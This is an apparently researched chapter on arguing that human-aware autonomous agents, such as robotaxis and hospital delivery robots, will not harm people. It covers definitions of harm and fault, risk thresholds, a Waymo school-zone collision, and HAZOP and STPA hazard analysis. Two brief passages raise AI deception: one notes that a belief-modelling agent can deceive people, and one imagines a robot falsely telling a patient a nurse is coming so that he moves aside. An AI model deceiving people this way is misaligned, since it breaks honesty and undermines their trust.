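# Safety assurance of human-aware autonomous agents: how to argue that an agent will not cause harm to people

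## What a human-aware agent is and what assurance means

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system will not injure them. For a lift or a kettle, those grounds come mostly from knowledge of the machine. Assurance is harder for systems that choose their own actions among people, such as driverless cars, hospital delivery robots and software assistants, because the outcome also depends on what those people do. Engineers assuring these systems borrow from older practices, including hazard analysis, mathematical proof, testing and written safety arguments.

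### Agents that take people into account

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous systems by their "capability to take decisions free from direct human control". A person sets the goal, such as taking a tray to a ward, and the system chooses the route, the speed and when to stop. An agent can be autonomous in this sense without representing people at all, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that treats a foot and a chair leg alike.

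Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, used "human-aware" to describe goal-directed autonomous systems that can interact, collaborate and team with people effectively. Two people who work together each form a rough mental model of what the other wants and can do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Kambhampati argued that an agent needs two such models, one of the person's goals and capabilities and one of what the person thinks the agent's goals and capabilities are.

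A search-and-rescue example shows how an agent can use the model of the person's expectations. A robot searches a disaster site for injured people while a human commander monitors it remotely, and both start with the same map. The robot finds debris blocking the shortest path, which the commander expects it to take. If the robot used only its own updated map, it would take another route and puzzle the commander. If it also models the commander's map, it can either clear the debris and take the expected path, which is less efficient, or take the better route and tell the commander that the shortest path is blocked.

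For safety assurance, a human-aware agent is one that represents the people around it (their position, likely actions, goals or beliefs) and uses this to decide what to do. A car that only extrapolates a cyclist's path qualifies. This definition is wider than Kambhampati's, which is about teamwork, because most of the people a car or delivery robot could injure are not working with it.

Robotaxis do much more than that. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks the path. The predictions let the car plan around where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds, as well as where the pedestrian is now.

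For a software agent, which has no body to keep out of people's way, being human-aware mostly means knowing what the user wants. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a lasting record of the user's goals, constraints and preferences from earlier sessions. If a developer asks for a web scraper without naming a library, the coding agent can check the record for the one that developer prefers. On a benchmark of vaguely worded tasks that came with records of past sessions, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, against 18.1% for a standard coding agent. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the users were simulated, so the gap may not be as large with current models or real people. In a separate three-week trial, 17 professional developers accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions in whole or in part. They rejected about one in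 seven, and rejecting a suggestion in a code editor takes a few seconds.

### Why awareness makes assurance harder

Awareness of people should generally make an agent safer. For example, a car that predicts a pedestrian's next step can brake earlier. But the argument that the agent is safe then depends on how people behave and how well the agent interprets their behavior, both of which change.

People change their behaviour when the agent is present. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a self-driving vehicle. When one side had to give way, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The vehicle hit nobody but made three emergency stops. It is less clear whether people take more risks with driverless cars than with human drivers. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey by Zhao and colleagues (2022) in which 493 people in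 Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles in risky situations. Intentions reported on a questionnaire are weak evidence of how people behave at the kerb, and an observational study by Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), reviewed in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), detected no difference in how pedestrians treated the two kinds of vehicle. An assurance team could not count on either finding lasting, because pedestrians who have learned that the cars always yield have more reason to walk out in front of them.

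The agent acts on its estimate of the person, and that estimate can lag behind events. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets someone crossing the road and cannot tell whether they are on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move along the road at up to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s. The car holds a probability for each possibility and updates it as the person moves. When the probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the car's safety check prepares only for pedestrian speeds. This lets the car drive less cautiously, but if the person is on a Segway after all, they may move four times as fast as the car has allowed for. The simulation also includes an adversary that learned to move so that the car's probabilities stayed nearly even, which made it hard for the car to identify the adversary in time.

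Estimates can also be wrong because developers expect the wrong behavior from people. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* describes a virtual-traffic experiment in which runners took more risks than walkers, and simulated cars struck runners several times. Developers have largely trained automated vehicles to expect the caution of walkers. They can also misjudge the person inside the car. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point to early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, whose design seemed to rest on the unrealistic expectation that drivers could return to full alertness and take over when the system encountered something unforeseen.

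These effects reinforce each other. Suppose developers retrain a car to yield sooner to runners, who notice and begin to cut in closer. The data that justified the change then no longer describe how runners behave. Agents that model beliefs raise a further worry. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent can use its model of what a person expects of it to deceive that person, as well as to explain itself.

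### An invented hospital

In an invented example, a fleet of 100 robots carries supplies along hospital corridors shared with staff, patients and visitors. Each robot moves at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, and hands items to people when it arrives. It tracks the people near it, predicts where they will walk and estimates whether somebody is reaching for the item it holds. When it detects an obstruction, it takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 m during the delay and 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so its stopping distance is 0.45 m.

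Diligent Robotics (2026) has Moxi robots delivering medications and lab samples in more than 25 US hospitals. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" among the people, doors and carts of hospital hallways. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes near is easier to argue safe, but it delivers slowly, so companies face steady commercial pressure to rely more on predictions of what people will do.

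### The basic vocabulary

*Harm* is injury or other damage to a person, though anyone writing a formal safety claim must choose among several exact definitions. A *hazard* is a state of the agent and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, a supply robot passing a door at full speed just as a patient is about to open it is a hazard, even if the patient then waits and no one is hurt. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The same robot can therefore pose two different risks, such as a bruised shin every month and a broken hip every ten years.

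The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and kinds of people that the designers intend the agent for and that their safety argument covers. For the hospital fleet, it might include dry corridors on adult wards but exclude the children's ward, where people are shorter and more likely to run.

A *property* is a precise statement about behaviour that somebody can check, such as "the robot is at rest before any contact". "The robot is careful" is too vague to check. An *assumption* is a condition that must hold in the world for a result about a model to apply there. The stopping distance of 0.45 m depends on several assumptions: the sensors detect the person, the delay never exceeds 0.2 s, and the brakes deliver 2 m/s² on that floor with that load. The property about contact also needs an assumption about people. If a visitor steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead and stands still,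 the robot travels 0.2 m before it starts to brake and is still moving at about 0.77 m/s when it reaches them. No part of the robot has failed, but the calculation did not account for someone stepping out that close.

*Verification* is checking whether the agent meets its written requirements. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof about a model of the agent, covering every case the model allows. *Validation* is checking whether the requirements are the right ones. For example, test engineers could verify on a marked floor that the robot always stops within 0.45 m. But a patient on crutches may still flinch and fall when it drives quickly toward them and stops half a metre away, and no braking test would reveal that the requirement was poor.

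The same problem occurs on city streets. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that a columnist named Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop when he was crossing a street. Company representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If the requirement was to avoid hitting pedestrians, the cars met it every time, but Fowler wanted them to obey the law on yielding regardless of whether they predicted he would cross.

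### Claim, argument and evidence

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated quality in a stated setting. When the quality is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The claim is at the top, the evidence (such as brake tests, proofs and incident records) is at the bottom, and the argument in between connects the two. For the hospital, flawless brake tests are evidence, but engineers also have to explain why stopping in 0.45 m protects people, which people it protects, and what happens to someone who appears at 0.3 m.

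Hawkins and colleagues offer a safety argument template for autonomous systems. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, though they leave others to define "sufficiently safe". Developers must show that they have dealt adequately with every hazardous scenario inside the operating domain, and argue separately that their list of scenarios is complete and correct. They must also show that the system remains sufficiently safe outside that domain, because a robot will eventually leave it, for example by entering the children's ward. The guidance covers assuring one system before it enters service, not the collective behaviour of a fleet. This omission matters with 100 robots, because two of them could each stop correctly and together block a patient who needs to reach an operating theatre.

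Safety cases predate autonomous agents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them to the British nuclear industry, where the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to a licensing scheme and a requirement for safety cases. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Regulations extended safety cases to the railways in 1994, while the government was privatising the network, and the UK defence ministry made them an essential part of procurement in 1996. Under this approach, regulators set goals instead of prescribing technical requirements, and operators had to demonstrate that their installations met those goals. This suits autonomous agents because nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of rules for them.

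There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because writing safety reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, and that no empirical study had shown regulation with safety cases to be more effective than regulation without them. Aircraft certification does not require them, and flying is extremely safe. Critics have also blamed them for a box-ticking attitude to safety. Wilkinson, an official who oversaw offshore safety in Australia, argued in *Safety Cases* (2002) that most of the benefit comes from the work of preparing the document. While preparing its case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is an anecdote from a supporter, but it plausibly shows how a written argument could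 make people safer.

Assuring the safety of a human-aware agent starts with stating the safety claim exactly, then searching for the ways people could be harmed and choosing a model of how people behave. The evidence comes from proofs, limits enforced while the agent runs, and tests. All of these methods are harder to apply to agents that run on general-purpose AI models, and even where each method succeeds, the separate guarantees together may not show that the agent is safe. The assurance case has to address this problem before anybody approves the agent, and somebody has to keep the case accurate once the agent is in service.

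## Stating the claim: harm, cause and acceptable risk

Engineers cannot prove the claim "the robot will not harm anyone" as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as harm, when the robot counts as the cause, or how much risk may remain. Depending on how these are specified, the claim can be impossible to meet or so easy to meet that it protects nobody.

### What counts as harm

Engineers usually define harm by its outcome. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) cites the international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines harm as injury or illness in people, or damage to property or the environment. This definition is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish an injury the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway.

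Two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in the harm they cause. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

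Richens and colleagues capture this preference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. If action a in circumstances x led to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where ā is the default action, the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that it might have produced, P is the probability of each, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with zero stops one patient's benefit from cancelling another's harm. The expected harm of an action, before anyone takes it, is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes.

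If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of treatment 2 is the chance that it kills someone who would otherwise have recovered, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. An agent can account for harm by subtracting λh from the utility of each outcome, where h is the harm and λ is how averse the agent is to causing it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

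Survival records alone would not reveal the 0.1, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Calculating it requires a causal model of how the treatment works. A hospital has the same difficulty with its robots, because an incident log can record that a patient fell beside one but not whether she would have fallen anyway.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. *Strict harm* also requires that the alternative would not have led to anything worse.

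In their example, a driverless car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the crash would have injured him more severely. Bob insists that with a warning he could have swerved to safety. If he is right, and warning him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle whether either condition holds, but it identifies them as the points on which Bob and the manufacturer disagree.

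The two definitions can give different results when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor took the default. Beckers and colleagues, who raised the case, say that the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues could avoid this result by making "no drug" the default, as they do for the two treatments, but then the measured harm depends on who picks the default. If a manufacturer picked its own approved behaviour, the formula would give zero harm for a hospital robot that kept to its approved speed and knocked down a frail patient.

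The simple formula also goes wrong when a second threat is close behind the first. Suppose a robot knocks over a patient whom a runaway trolley would have hit a moment later, causing the same injuries. She would have been hurt either way, so the formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues' test lets us hold fixed the fact that the trolley never touched her, and the robot then counts as having harmed her. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate version that gives the same answer in such cases.

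A robot can also hurt people without touching them, for example when a patient on crutches flinches and falls. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that robots need a separate check before any social act that is hard to take back, such as greeting someone who is on the phone or reaching for an object before its owner has agreed. They built one for a humanoid robot, which turns its head and then its body towards a person, and speaks only if the person keeps paying attention. In a replay of one recorded encounter at a doorway, the robot spoke after about 10 seconds with the check, and after about 3 seconds when it relied only on an estimate of the person's engagement. They propose a user study but report no results from one, so it is unclear whether the wait spares anyone distress. A count of injuries such as broken hips should include falls caused by fright, though probably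 not awkward greetings.

Deception is harder to classify. Suppose a robot needs a confused patient to move out of its way and falsely tells him that a nurse is coming to his room. If he goes back and nothing bad follows, the lie is not a harm under either definition, unless the measure of wellbeing includes being told the truth. A hospital that objects to the lie itself can forbid it separately or widen the definition of harm, as Nolte and colleagues do, to cover violations of things people value, such as mobility or legality. However, each addition to the definition needs its own measure and evidence.

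### When the agent is the cause

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni treated the law as a practical problem for software agents. They asked "how do we stop our artifacts from causing us harm" while they carry out our orders (quoted in Gordon, 2011, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*). They proposed letting people name conditions that the agent must not disturb, and others that it must restore if it disturbs them.

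Gordon considered the law too general to implement directly and suggested replacing it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file." The agents in her study followed plans with a finite number of states and could change those plans as they learned. After each change, a program rechecked every reachable state to see whether the property still held, unless she had already proved that changes of that type could not break it.

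Such properties leave out much of the law. An agent that never deletes a file can still send it to a stranger, or say nothing while a failing disk destroys it. The clause about inaction is the most demanding. A hospital robot that followed it literally might never finish a delivery, because it could nearly always help someone on the ward.

Rules for driverless cars require less. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft UN rules from early 2026, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

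"Cause" can mean several things here. On the loosest reading, a car causes any collision that would not have happened if it had stayed in the garage. That covers nearly all of its collisions, even one in which a drunk driver rams it at a red light. In May 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed a clarification in *ADS* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers would analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during testing. If the system had played a part, they would have to show before approval how they had dealt with it. After deployment, the process for reporting collisions would take account of local law.

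Fault is a narrower idea than cause. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to express it mathematically. They argued that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is instead meant to ensure that the car is never to blame. It sets safe distances and rules for cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The car must also avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

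The rule for following another vehicle shows how this works. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. Leaving out any acceleration by the rear car while it reacts, the minimum gap is

gap = v₁t + v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's reaction time, b₁ is the braking it can rely on and b₂ is the hardest braking the model assumes of the front car.

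Suppose a hospital robot follows a porter, both moving at 1.0 m/s, and its engineers assume that nobody on foot slows faster than 4 m/s². The porter needs 1.0²/(2 × 4) = 0.125 m to stop and the robot needs 0.45 m, so the robot has to stay 0.325 m behind. If the porter walks into a closed door and stops instantly, the robot hits him at about 0.7 m/s. The collision bruises him even though the robot is not at fault, since it kept the required distance and he stopped faster than the engineers assumed anyone would.

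*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) criticises the assumptions behind RSS because braking depends on the road's slope, curvature and surface, all of which can change partway through a stop. A car that allows for the worst combination may have to drive very cautiously, and in some situations it still cannot guarantee safety.

Another objection applies to fault-based claims in general. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the surrounding risks. By the time a child is in the road, it may be too late for braking to help, but the car set its speed several seconds earlier. RSS does require caution where the view is blocked, but how much depends on how fast the engineers assume somebody might run out.

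A workable position between avoiding blame and Asimov's duty to rescue is that the agent should stay out of situations where it can reasonably foresee being unable to avoid hurting someone. Engineers must still decide what is foreseeable, but this requirement makes them responsible for the robot's speed as well as its braking.

### How much risk is acceptable

The strictest position is that no risk is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues call this an absolute notion of safety and observe that the general public may lean towards it, while engineers accept a risk that is low enough. A car could avoid all risk only by staying parked. The UK Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated Vehicles*, calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

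A numerical rate is clearer. If each of the 100 hospital robots works ten hours a day all year, the fleet accumulates 365,000 robot-hours a year, and one broken hip every ten years is one per 3.65 million robot-hours. Anyone can check such a rate after the event, but checking it beforehand is much harder, and the Department for Transport decided against a numerical target partly for this reason. Early British fleets of self-driving vehicles will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and collision rates for human drivers vary by type of road.

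British workplace law instead requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose padding the robots costs £200 each, or £20,000 for the fleet, and prevents one broken hip in ten years. The hospital would struggle to argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate.

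This test can require improvements even when a fleet is already fairly safe. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous machine could pass if every remedy were prohibitively expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combined the test with upper limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which suggested a limit for members of the public of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

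Vehicle regulators have generally preferred to compare the machine with a human driver. UN News (2026) reports that under the UN rules adopted in June, manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk". Nolte and colleagues report that two earlier sets of rules, one from the UN and one from the EU, define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. Under that definition, a system poses no unreasonable risk if it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

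If the standard is a human driver, it still matters which driver. The Department for Transport recounts that the UK's Law Commissions considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is easier to beat than the careful driver that the department chose. People in its public workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. Draft guidance for the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, where it takes a careful and competent driver to be someone skilled enough to enter the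 training programme for driving examiners.

An overall comparison can also conceal who bears the risk. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average while hitting more runners. Under the British draft principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. US accident investigators describe the collision in a preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly between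 it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. In March 2026 the investigators had not determined the probable cause.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the impact carried less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's reactions prevented a much worse injury.

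But the comparison tests only reactions, because it puts the human driver in the situation the car was already in. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's view that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, planned to investigate whether the car had used appropriate caution. The document opening the investigation, which Koopman quotes, mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby.

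A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. Under constant braking over a given distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so at 15 mph the car would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming that she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. On those assumptions, driving 2 mph slower would have helped her more than the car's fast reactions did.

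The verdict therefore depends on the baseline. The car fails a claim of zero harm. It may well pass a claim about fault, since it was under the speed limit and the girl ran out between stopped vehicles. It would fail that claim if the investigators decided that 17 mph was careless. If Waymo's model is right, the car did better than the always-attentive driver would have, but probably worse than the careful one. A single minor injury is almost no evidence of whether the fleet meets a numerical rate.

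The definitions of harm also give different results depending on the default chosen. If the default action is that of Waymo's attentive human driver, the counterfactual formula gives zero harm, because that driver would have hurt her more. If the default is a car travelling at 15 mph, her whole injury counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition also counts it as harm if the default level of wellbeing is being unhurt, since driving more slowly would have spared her. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* likewise distinguishes the always-attentive driver from the careful one. Comparing the car with the careful driver means asking whether it drove cautiously enough for a chaotic school drop-off.

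### A claim for the hospital robots

For the hospital fleet, a usable top claim might read:

> On the dry corridors of the adult wards, the robots will cause serious injury to patients, visitors or staff no more than once per million robot-hours. No group of people there will be at greater risk from the robots than from careful porters making the same deliveries. An injury counts if it leaves someone worse off than before they met the robot and the robot could have avoided it by acting differently, then or earlier. It counts whoever was at fault and whether or not the robot touched them. The hospital will take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

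"Serious" needs a definition, such as any injury that requires more than first aid. Bruises and frights need a separate limit, and a ban on telling people falsehoods would be a separate property. The claim does not cover rescuing people from other dangers. It defines injury relative to the person's earlier condition, as Beckers and colleagues' definition allows, so the manufacturer cannot excuse an injury by saying that the robot kept to the approved speed.

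One serious injury per million robot-hours would mean about one injury every 2.7 years for this fleet. A hospital that considers this rate too high can set a lower one, but it will then need more evidence to support the claim.

Under this wording, if the visitor who steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead of a robot is seriously hurt in the collision, the injury counts even though the brakes worked perfectly. At 0.75 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, the robot would have stopped in 0.29 m, just short of the visitor. Slowing to that speed for 2 m at each doorway adds about 0.7 seconds per door, which the hospital could hardly call disproportionate.

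## Finding the ways people could be harmed

The claim for the hospital fleet covers every serious injury that a robot could have avoided, so the engineers need a list of the ways such injuries could happen. They compile it by hazard analysis, in which analysts describe the task and go through the description piece by piece, asking what could go wrong. For each problem, they record the possible harm, its causes and a requirement that would prevent it.

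The most common techniques look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider what would happen if each component broke. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both techniques suit components such as brakes and sensors. They are less useful when a patient lets go of a handle to scratch her nose, because nothing has broken and there is no known failure rate for what she did. When people are part of the system, analysts also have to describe what those people do and consider what happens if they do something else.

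### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. A team takes each parameter of a chemical plant, such as temperature or flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "More" temperature means overheating, and "reverse" flow means the product runs backwards. The team then discusses the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it.

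HAZOP parameters such as temperature and flow have no obvious equivalent for a robot helping someone out of a chair. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) instead takes its parameters from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and other systems. Use cases list the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task. Sequence diagrams show the messages between the person and the robot, including physical signals such as a push on a handle. State machines show the robot's modes and what triggers each transition between them. The analyst applies guide words to every condition, message and transition.

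Guiochet's main example is a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand, walk and sit. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. Standing up has nine conditions, so applying six guide words to each gives 54 deviations to consider.

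For the whole walker, the analyst considered 1,208 deviations and identified 16 hazards. Robotics experts at an earlier workshop had found only six of them. The experts missed collisions with anyone other than the patient. They also missed the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an intervention, a hazard that only one of the 1,208 deviations revealed. Guiochet's laboratory developed the method and trained the analyst, so this was not an independent test. Still, experts who think about dangers without a checklist plausibly concentrate on the patient and forget other people in the room.

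The analysis took less than half a month of one person's time, but *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes HAZOP-UML as demanding in practice, because someone has to draw the diagrams first.

### Unsafe control actions

Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the plane forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

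System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this type in four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls.
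3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out why a controller might do this. In Moscow, the pilots' process model included thrust reversers that had deployed.

STPA assumes the worst case, so the analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should catch it.

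Suppose a patient takes a water jug from a hospital robot and rests her other hand on the robot to steady herself. The gripper correctly detects that it is empty. The planning software treats an empty gripper as the end of the delivery and drives the robot away, and she falls. The gripper, software and wheels all work as specified. The unsafe control action is driving off while somebody is leaning on the robot, and it happens because the software's process model does not represent leaning.

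The table adds three deviations that guide words suggest for the same handover. The times in it are invented.

| Deviation | Possible harm | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: the robot lets go before the patient has a firm grip | She lunges for the falling jug and falls | The software mistakes a touch for a grip | Let go only after she has held most of the weight for 0.5 s |
| Late: the robot holds on while she pulls | She pulls harder and topples when the jug comes free | The engineers set the release for stronger people | Let go within 1 s of her taking most of the weight |
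| Other than: a visitor takes the jug | He gives it to a patient who must not drink before surgery | The robot offers the jug to whoever reaches first | Check the recipient's wristband before offering the jug |
| Early: the robot drives off while she leans on it | She falls | The software treats an empty gripper as the end of the handover | Stay still until nobody has touched the robot for 2 s |

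Together, the requirements for early and late release leave the robot just half a second in which to let go, and only trials with frail patients could show whether that suits them. The requirement to stay still creates a new problem, because a confused patient who won't let go could keep the robot blocking a corridor. The analysts therefore have to go through the table again after adding requirements.

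### What each method tends to miss

In HAZOP-UML, the analyst looks for departures from the interaction that the designers intend. If the intended interaction is itself dangerous, the analyst may find no deviation to record. The hospital's engineers intended the robot to drive off with an empty gripper. The guide word "early" would have exposed the danger only if the diagram had already included a condition that the patient must be clear of the robot. STPA is better suited to finding this hazard because the analyst considers when a command would be dangerous, whether or not the command follows the design. STPA also covers causes in more depth, whereas HAZOP-UML is meant only to identify hazards.

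STPA is weaker at capturing where people are, because its control structure does not usually show physical proximity, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A visitor walking behind the robot gives it no commands and receives none, so analysts can easily leave her out, even though the robot could back into her. Guiochet adds that STPA does not model scenarios, and that treating users as "controllers" is an unclear way to describe their interaction with a robot. HAZOP-UML can overlook the visitor too, but its guide word "as well as" prompts analysts to ask what else might be happening.

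Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA has found everything the others found and more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) reports an experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. The experiment did not include HAZOP. Because guide words and STPA have different weaknesses, a team that has the resources for both should use both.

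### A robot that has to hold the patient

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for MammoBot, a two-armed research robot. MammoBot supports people with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiographers cannot hold them because of the radiation. Standards for robots that work near people mostly aim to limit contact, but MammoBot has to hold the patient in an uncomfortable position. Patients would also be unfamiliar with the robot, since they would use it only once every three years.

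The team drew the workflow with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. They then applied SHARD, a variant of HAZOP with five guide words: omission, commission (doing something without a valid trigger), early, late and value (a wrong reading or amount). Across 18 actions and decisions, they recorded 77 deviations and rated 33 of them as high hazards. They used STPA only for human actions and found 35 unsafe ones, such as a radiographer accepting a patient's posture before the patient has settled. They also listed seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much.

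Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken parts. In response, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. For example, one original requirement was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands within a second. In the revised version, the robot may act only once it has finished starting up, the posture is valid and the patient is ready.

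Read literally, this revision would also hold back a command to stop, which the radiographer is most likely to need when the posture has gone wrong. Another requirement gives stop requests their own high-priority channel, but the engineers would have to state that this requirement takes precedence.

The analysis is based on a diagram and expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested the revised requirements with patients. Its severity scale has only one level, "annoyance", for all non-physical harm. Stefanakos and colleagues want to extend the scale because a patient's irritation can grow into distress.

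### From a hazard to a formal requirement

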